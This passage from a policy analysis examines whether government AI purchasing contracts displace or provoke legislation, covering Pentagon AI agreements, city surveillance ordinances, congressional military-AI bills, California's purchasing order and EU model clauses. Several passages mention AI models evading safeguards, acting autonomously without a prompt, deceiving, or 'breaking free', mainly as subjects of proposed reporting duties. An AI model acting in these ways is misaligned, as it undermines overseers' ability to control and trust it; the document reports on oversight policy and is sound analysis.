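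The Pentagon's recent conduct seems to fit the claimed loss of appetite. In the defense act for fiscal 2026, Congress authorized a testing environment for AI, a team to evaluate it and a subcommittee to oversee it. According to Kane and Chaudhry, by August 2026 the department had missed the deadlines for all three and had set up none of them.

The order of events suggests that the dislike of rules came before the large AI agreements. President Trump ordered agencies to streamline defense purchasing in April 2025, and Hegseth halved the testing office in May. The Pentagon awarded its four large AI agreements in July, so they cannot have caused those decisions. The order to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts followed in January 2026. Some of the staff cuts are older still. GAO found that 22 of 40 defense organizations had planned civilian cuts in at least one year between fiscal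 2023 and 2025.

Similarly, British ministers decided against a new AI law, then left public buyers to apply the principles. Tillipman describes how, when a government removes its standard purchasing rules, more depends on what the parties negotiate. A government that dislikes rules therefore ends up relying on contracts even if it has no preference for them.

The Pentagon's earlier history also counts against the idea that contracts themselves reduce support for rules. For more than a decade it used contract clauses to tighten its cybersecurity requirements, and it eventually required outside inspections. The change since then has been in its leaders' attitude to rules.

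Contracts could still strengthen an existing dislike of rules. Officials who have an "any lawful use" clause do not need a new rule to try a new use. Kane and Chaudhry report that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 went further and told the Pentagon to end contracts with companies that restrict how it uses their technology. That removes the suppliers most likely to argue for limits. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing AI, so the administration has not given up on rules altogether. But the memorandum did not assign an office to ensure that AI systems are reliable, or direct money to that work.

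To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare agencies with similar leaders but different reliance on negotiated terms, and see which later proposed rules. The interviews and contract collections were not designed for that comparison. For now, they support the view that contracts are more often a result of weak interest in regulation than a cause of it.

### Police surveillance and the councils that took back control

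City councils have sometimes taken back decisions that officials had made through purchases. *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (Crump, 2016) describes how officials came to make such decisions. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the federal government made tens of billions of dollars available to state and local law enforcement for equipment and training. The main grant programs did not require that elected officials choose the technology or that anyone write rules for its use.

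| Place | What officials acquired | What elected representatives knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | A drone, and a wireless network with 30 cameras | They learned about the drone from the press, and police gave an incomplete account of the cameras | An ordinance requiring council approval |
| Oakland | A center that combined the city's surveillance feeds | City staff told them, and they approved it unanimously before grasping what it could do | Limits on the center, a privacy policy that residents helped to write and a standing privacy committee |
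| San Diego region | Facial recognition for police phones and tablets | Members of the regional board were only dimly aware of it | A policy on its use and board approval of grant applications |

In 2008 Seattle's council accepted a federal grant of about $3.6 million, which the ordinance described as money for training emergency workers. Police spent roughly $82,500 of it on a small drone. Council member Nick Licata recalled, "We didn't even know we owned drones." Council members found out in 2012, after the digital rights group EFF sued for a list of authorized drone users.

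The camera network caused a second dispute. Police had told the council that the cameras would watch the port and the shoreline, but also installed some in parts of downtown where many people lived. Reporters then discovered that the network could track anyone carrying a device with wi-fi. The mayor canceled the drone program, and the network stayed switched off.

In 2013 the council unanimously passed the first American ordinance requiring city departments to get its approval before acquiring surveillance equipment and to submit rules on how they would use the equipment and who could see the data. This was a backlash in which a purchase led directly to legislation. But the ordinance exempted temporary use in criminal investigations based on reasonable suspicion, and it covered equipment but not software. More than two years later, police had not asked the council to approve a single purchase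 under it. They may have held back from buying or used the exemptions. A lawyer at the local American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) thought the ordinance had worked, and noted that police sought the council's approval for facial recognition even though the law did not require it.

Crump chose these cases because a news outlet or a nonprofit had exposed them and left a detailed record. She warns that they cannot support conclusions about cause and effect. Cities where nobody discovered the purchase would not appear in her study, so the study shows how a backlash happens but not how often.

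Other places later adopted similar laws, helped by a model ordinance that the ACLU promotes as *Community Control Over Police Surveillance*. In Austin, Texas, a dispute over a security contract for city parks helped produce a citywide proposal, according to Stateside's *The Regulatory Shift in Municipal Surveillance*. The council adopted it in April 2026. Departments must now get approval before using new surveillance technology and publish a report on its effects on civil liberties four weeks before buying it, according to *Austin adopts stricter oversight of city surveillance technology use*, a summary on the campaign site Stop Flock.

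These laws close part of the gap that Johnson's interviewees described, because the duty to seek approval depends on what a tool does rather than what it costs. Free trials have been a common way around purchasing rules. EFF (2025) points out that by the time a police department has to pay, it can present the purchase as continuing an existing service. EFF, which campaigns against such systems, counted at least 23 places that ended or rejected contracts or trials in 2025 with Flock Safety, a maker of license plate readers.

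Councils that must approve police technology do not always refuse it. In December 2025, San Diego's council voted on disputed police technology for the first time under an ordinance more than three years old. Most public comments opposed the technology, many out of fear that federal immigration officers would get the data, but the council backed the police (Times of San Diego's *City Council Backs SDPD Surveillance Policies Despite Opposition* (2025)). In Berkeley, California, the police chief asked the council in June 2026 to approve policies for video feeds and investigative software, after the council gave directions on them in May (City of Berkeley's *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Submissions for Community Video Streams and Investigative Software* (2026)).

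Councils had advantages that Congress lacks with the Pentagon's AI agreements. They controlled the police budget, residents could see some of the cameras, and public records requests exposed much of the rest. Even so, their control depends on having the final say over the contract. In Denver, the council unanimously rejected an extension of Flock's contract, but Mayor Mike Johnston extended it anyway.

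## What legislatures did next

Denver's mayor could extend a surveillance contract that the city council had rejected. Congress has a stronger tool than the council had, because a law that banned a use of AI would remove that use from all the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clauses at once. In the months after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, members of Congress introduced several bills that would work this way, and a Senate committee adopted part of them. None had become law by December 9, 2026.

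### Five bills on military AI

Arms Control Today describes proposals from several Democratic senators, most of which they introduced in early June.

| Sponsors | What the bill would settle |
|---|---|
| Elissa Slotkin | Whether the Pentagon may use AI to kill without a person's authorization, to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or to launch a nuclear weapon (it may not) |
| Kirsten Gillibrand | Whether AI may help to target nuclear weapons (it may not) |
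| Mark Kelly, with Representative Suhas Subramanyam | How much human judgment the use of an autonomous weapon requires |
| Adam Schiff | Which design and safety requirements autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must meet |
| Chris Coons and Jack Reed | Whether the Pentagon's own rule on human judgment becomes law, along with its review process |

Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026), covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input once switched on. Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person chose. A missile that steers itself toward an aircraft the pilot picked is semi-autonomous, so Schiff's bill covers much more of the existing arsenal.

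Slotkin's bill comes closest to the two limits that Anthropic refused to drop. It would make them rules for the department itself, whichever company supplied the model. The other weapons bills mostly set conditions, and a use that met them would still be allowed under an "any lawful use" clause. For example, Slotkin's bill would generally bar the Army from using drones that attack vehicles without a person approving each strike. A bill that sets conditions would allow the drones once they had passed the required tests and officers had a way to stop them.

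### What the Senate committee adopted

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act on June 10, two days after Coons and Reed introduced their bill. The committee's Republican majority agreed to include most of the Coons-Reed text and substantial parts of the Kelly-Subramanyam bill. The two parties had probably negotiated the wording beforehand, since two days is very little time to study a proposal.

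The draft would require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase from the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons. In a June letter to both armed services committees, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, objected that the phrase has no definition and that the department can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. The committee's text would fully answer the second objection and partly answer the first. It leaves "appropriate" undefined but lists what a system must have:

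- a way for human operators to supervise it, and a way for them to intervene or shut it down;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people controlling it;
- records of the data and logic it used to select targets;
- compliance with the law of armed conflict, treaties, the rules of engagement and the department's own policy.

The records could matter most in a dispute. Under the current contracts, a supplier or a member of Congress who suspects that the military has misused a model has little to examine. An inspector general could check a log of how the system chose a target, although the department would hold the log and might classify it. Recording "logic" will also be harder for a language model than for a radar-guided gun, because developers cannot fully explain why a language model gives a particular answer.

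The committee's draft would write the directive's review process into law, add criteria for testing, and create a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. It would make the office that oversees operational testing responsible for checking that weapons work as expected. This would add work to an office whose staff Hegseth cut by about half in 2025. Arms Control Today reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut the office's funding by two thirds. The department has already missed deadlines that Congress set for AI oversight in the previous year's act.

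The committee proposed banning the Pentagon from using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought the same rule in 2023, before the Anthropic dispute. The committee did not adopt Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting, so the Pentagon could still use AI to recommend which sites to strike as long as a person decided whether to launch.

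The draft as a whole favors autonomous weapons. It urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the committee also wants to clear the way for a new military command for robotic and autonomous systems. Anthropic had refused to let Claude operate fully autonomous weapons, but the committee would allow them if commanders can exercise "ultimate human responsibility". A legislature can therefore act after a contract dispute and still reject the supplier's position. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcomed the Senate's steps but found important gaps remaining in civilian protection.

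### The surveillance question

Anthropic's other limit, on domestic surveillance, did worse in committee. Arms Control Today notes that the Senate text, like the Coons-Reed bill behind it, has less specific protections against such surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals. Existing law was weakest on this subject, and OpenAI had obtained a contract clause on it in March.

Displacement could explain this. If senators believed that OpenAI's clause had dealt with the worst abuses, they had less reason to fight for detailed wording. But the clause covers one supplier, and senators had seen only the part the company published. Establishing displacement would require evidence that a senator cited the clause as a reason for accepting weaker language.

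The committee's jurisdiction is a simpler explanation. The judiciary and intelligence committees handle surveillance law and guard that role closely. An armed services committee can write rules for weapons on its own, but detailed limits on collecting Americans' data would have drawn objections from colleagues and delayed a bill that has to pass every year. Party politics may also have contributed, because Republicans controlled the committee and had to accept whatever went into the draft.

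### The House version

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own draft on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The House passed the bill on July 22, according to Speaker Mike Johnson's *House Republicans Are Rebuilding the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026).

The House mostly told the Pentagon to write requirements, while the Senate committee wrote them into the statute. A list of proposals from a House Armed Services subcommittee includes an update of the policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems, a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. The framework resembles Hegseth's goal of adopting leading models within 30 days of their release.

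The House did address one problem that the Pentagon's directive largely misses. The directive concerns weapons, but the military mostly uses language models to advise people who then use weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House plan would require guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about using force. The guidelines would cover planning, developing targets, matching weapons to them and recommending attacks. For example, a system like Maven might propose 50 targets in an hour to an officer who approves each one. This involves no autonomous weapon, but the officer may have about a minute to check each proposal. Critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move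 faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The House approach would let the department that negotiates the AI contracts decide the content of those guidelines. A secretary who wanted few limits could comply by writing permissive guidelines. Congress could read and criticize the guidelines, but it does not have access to most of the contracts.

### The text of December 8

The full Senate never took up its committee's bill, so negotiators worked from the House-passed bill and a committee draft. The negotiated text from the U.S. House of Representatives, dated the evening of December 8, is a new House bill. It had no number yet, so neither chamber could have voted on it.

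Its title on research and testing contains little about AI. It includes a pilot program on tools that protect the data in AI systems, autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels, and a section on the deputy directors of the operational testing office. The Senate committee's own bill did not put the rules on human judgment in that title either, so their absence there does not mean that negotiators dropped them. The committee's work will count as codification only if the act that reaches the president includes those rules.

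Supporters of the Senate's requirements for autonomous weapons have reason to worry that negotiators will remove those requirements. In 2025 negotiators removed repair provisions that both chambers had adopted. This December they were expected to remove a program for defense cooperation with Israel that was also in both chambers' versions, according to Anadolu's *US lawmakers set to drop controversial Israel defense integration plan*. The autonomous weapons requirements have weaker support than either, because the House preferred to have the Pentagon update its own policy.

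If the requirements become law, they will bind all eight of the Pentagon's classified-network suppliers through the department, whatever the terms of each agreement. They will also make OpenAI's contract more stable, because it relies on a Pentagon policy that a future secretary could otherwise rewrite.

### Reporting by large AI contractors

In October, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Gillibrand proposed a law that works through purchasing instead of replacing it. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. It would give the defense secretary 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. The companies would have to do the following:

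1. Describe their security practices and who has access to their models' weights.
2. Report past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted on its own without a prompt.
3. Certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate and complete.
4. Report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering them.
5. Report serious vulnerabilities and worrying model behavior within seven days of finding that they are material.

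Much of this extends duties that already exist in contracts. The Pentagon's cybersecurity clause has had a 72-hour deadline for reporting attacks since 2015, and GSA's new AI clause also uses periods of 72 hours and seven days. The Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, a bill from early June, contained a similar list of "materially concerning" model behavior, including deception and unauthorized autonomous action. If the Banks-Gillibrand bill passes, Congress will have given a contracting method a basis in statute, as it did for FedRAMP.

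The bill would regulate the suppliers but not the department's own use of AI. Pentagon officials would learn if a model tended to evade safeguards, but the public might not, and the reporting duty would not stop officials from using the model for surveillance. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was moving ahead "without commonsense guardrails", while Banks emphasized theft by foreign adversaries. The reporting requirement suited both of them, which is probably why the bill attracted a Republican sponsor when most of the June bills did not.

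Because the bill ties the duty to report to contracts, companies with smaller deals would not have to report. If the Pentagon excludes a developer entirely, as it did Anthropic, that developer would have no reason to report under the bill once its deals end, even if it makes one of the most capable models in the world.

### The general frontier AI bills

Only a general statute would close that gap. Vincent presents the Banks-Gillibrand bill as a way to use the Pentagon's purchasing power until Congress passes broader rules for the AI industry, which it has not done. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models and would leave stricter state laws in place.

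| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before a company can release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican supporter) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for harm that models cause to outsiders without their developers intending it |

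Purchase contracts are unlikely to explain the lack of a general AI law. They cover only the government's own use of AI, so they leave out most of what supporters of such a law want. Transformer's comparison also suggests that supporters were still making their demands at the end of the year.

### The August safety arrangements

A private arrangement between the White House and the AI companies is more likely to have displaced legislation, because it concerned the safety of the models themselves. Tucker (2026) reported in August, in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, that the two sides were working on secret safety measures and that the companies were offering ideas to keep their federal contracts. Lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

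In the models, a company restrains itself to avoid a law, but here the companies also had sales to protect. A company that fears losing federal business may offer a safety measure even if a bill has no chance of passing Congress, much as Microsoft offered free security upgrades partly because they would lead to sales. The White House could then present the measure as a reason to wait on legislation.

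Secrecy makes it harder for contracts to substitute for legislation, because legislators who do not know what the companies have promised cannot judge whether it is enough. In this case they complained. The arrangements could still delay a law by giving the president a reason to oppose one. A veto threat that cited them would be good evidence of that, as would a sponsor withdrawing a bill after a private briefing.

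In September, as the debate over AI safety was intensifying, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that some senators wanted to make it easier for AI companies to cooperate. An antitrust exemption lets competitors make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid. If it covered safety, every leading developer could adopt the same limit without fearing that a rival would win business by refusing. That would remove the main obstacle to voluntary restraint in the economists' models. It might also weaken support for a statute, and so help companies avoid stricter rules, because Malhotra's respondents were most reassured when a whole industry took part.

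### California's purchasing order

In California, the statutes came first. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. SB 896, passed in 2024, requires state agencies to tell people when generative AI is communicating with them about public services and how to reach a human employee.

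Newsom extended California's AI policy to state purchasing in March 2026, about a month after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Executive Order N-5-26 gave state officials 120 days, until late July, to recommend new certifications for companies that want state business. The companies would explain how they guard against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights, including unlawful surveillance. The order also calls for the state to do its own review of federal supply chain risk designations, so that California agencies might keep buying from a company the federal government had excluded.

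The order and SB 53 apply to different companies. A small firm that sells a benefits chatbot to the state would need the certification but would be far too small for SB 53 to cover. A leading developer that never sells to California's government would not need the certification but would still have to report incidents under SB 53. The certification may also require less than SB 53, because companies would explain their own safeguards, much as they do when they fill in a city's FactSheet. Its value will depend on whether a state official checks the answers and can refuse a purchase.

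An earlier order suggests what may follow. In September 2023 Newsom issued Executive Order N-12-23, which called for purchasing guidelines on generative AI and an analysis of the risks it posed to critical infrastructure. A year later, the legislature codified part of the order in SB 896, which made the risk analysis a legal duty of officials but left the purchasing rules to the agencies.

Little suggests that the 2023 order displaced legislation. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broad AI safety bill, in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. He signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. SB 53 would have been unnecessary if state purchasing rules had satisfied him or the legislature.

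Federal politics gives California another reason to regulate AI through purchasing. President Trump and leading Republicans have tried to override state AI laws. Congress left their proposal out of the defense act in December 2025 after resistance from both parties, MeriTalk reported. That same month, Trump signed an executive order seeking a federal law to override state AI rules, except those covering states' own purchases and use of AI. A governor who expects Congress to override state statutes may therefore consider contracts a safer place for rules. If Congress does so, purchasing could become states' main way to influence AI companies, and the lack of state laws would then be a cause of the reliance on contracts rather than a result of it.

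### The EU's model clauses

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. In autumn 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the act, a group of public buyers supported by the Commission published model contract clauses based on the proposal. The clauses built on terms that the city of Amsterdam had developed in 2018 for buying algorithms. The act came into force in August 2024, and a revised version of the clauses followed in March 2025.

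Under the clauses, the supplier promises to meet the act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a welfare payment. The supplier agrees to manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, allow human oversight, and meet levels of accuracy and security. One clause in the 2023 version went further than the Commission's proposal. If the buyer requests it, the supplier must help explain an individual result, including which changes to the input would have led to a different result. A person whom a system had flagged for a benefits check might learn, for example, that a missing address was the reason.

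The final act gave people affected by decisions involving some high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role. Parliament had proposed such a right before the 2023 clauses appeared, so the clauses cannot have been its source. Amsterdam's earlier terms might have had some influence, but buyers and legislators were also responding to the same public debate about unexplained decisions.

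The clauses and the act differ because a contract must supply details that a statute can leave to others. The act relies on technical standards and regulators to establish how accurate a system must be. The clauses leave that to the nearly empty annexes that Sanchez-Graells criticized, which the buyer must fill in. A town that copies the clauses without completing the annexes has a contract that requires accuracy without specifying how accurate the system must be. The clauses also omit ordinary commercial matters such as payment and liability, which the parties must settle in the main agreement.

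In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. A buyer who had already signed the clauses would still have the supplier's promises during any delay, so a contract can protect people earlier than the law it came from. Such contracts may also make the delay easier to defend, because public bodies that want the protections can still get them. People dealing with private employers and lenders would go without the protections during the delay, because the clauses do not cover those businesses.

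The EU's AI Act does not bear directly on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because it exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. European governments that buy AI for their armed forces also have to rely on contracts, national law and the law of armed conflict.

### Which outcome, and what else could explain it

Backlash fits the American events best. Members of Congress introduced several bills within about three months of the dispute, and Slotkin's bill covered the same two subjects as Anthropic's limits. But only a committee and one chamber have acted so far, and the October bill's sponsors did not mention Anthropic when they explained the bill to Vincent.

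The Iran war is the strongest rival explanation. Claude was proposing targets in the war, and legislators would have had questions about that even if the Pentagon and Anthropic had never disagreed. Field describes a year of public friction between Congress and the Pentagon over the war and the dismissal of senior officers, which would make members of both parties more willing to restrict the department. The war and the dispute happened at the same time, so comparing dates cannot separate their effects.

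The subjects of the bills partly separate the effects of the war from those of the contract dispute. A war abroad is a good reason to legislate on targeting and autonomous weapons, but it does not explain bills on the surveillance of Americans, which are much easier to trace to the dispute. Since the committee adopted detailed rules on weapons and weaker ones on surveillance, the dispute may have influenced the final text less than the number of bills suggests.

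Congress might also have legislated on military AI in any case, because it does so nearly every year. The fiscal 2026 act, which negotiators finished before the dispute became public, contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, including a framework for assessing the Pentagon's models, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Lawfare notes that one year's defense act gave the National Security Agency's AI security center a basis in statute and the next year's gave it new duties. Part of the 2026 text is similarly routine, since the proposed human-judgment rule comes from a 14-year-old internal Pentagon directive and the proposed nuclear ban from a 2023 bill. OpenAI's contract relied on the same directive, but the committee could have copied the directive without the contract.

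Party control explains less than one might expect. Democrats wrote most of the bills, yet Republicans accepted a Democratic text on autonomous weapons in two days, and members of both parties resisted the attempt to override state laws. The parties seem to agree most easily when a rule matches what the Pentagon already does or protects it from its suppliers. Rules that would stop the department from doing something it wants to do have been harder to agree on.

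Industry lobbying probably played a smaller part than it did in the defeat of the right to repair. A manufacturer loses repair income when the military gains access to its data, but an AI developer loses little if a commander has to supervise a drone. Some developers would welcome a statute, since they would no longer have to insist on limits that a competitor might drop. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the four leaders of the armed services committees in October, but business groups write such letters every year, and one letter does not show that companies opposed the AI rules. Suppliers are more likely to resist the Banks-Gillibrand bill, because it would require them to disclose their models' failures to the Pentagon and keep certifying that the information was accurate.

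The American bills show no sign of entrenchment yet, such as a longer deadline for models already in classified systems. The eight agreements date only from May 2026, and the department claims it can replace a supplier within six months. If Congress waits several years, its members will hear much more about the cost of changing systems that the armed forces use every day.
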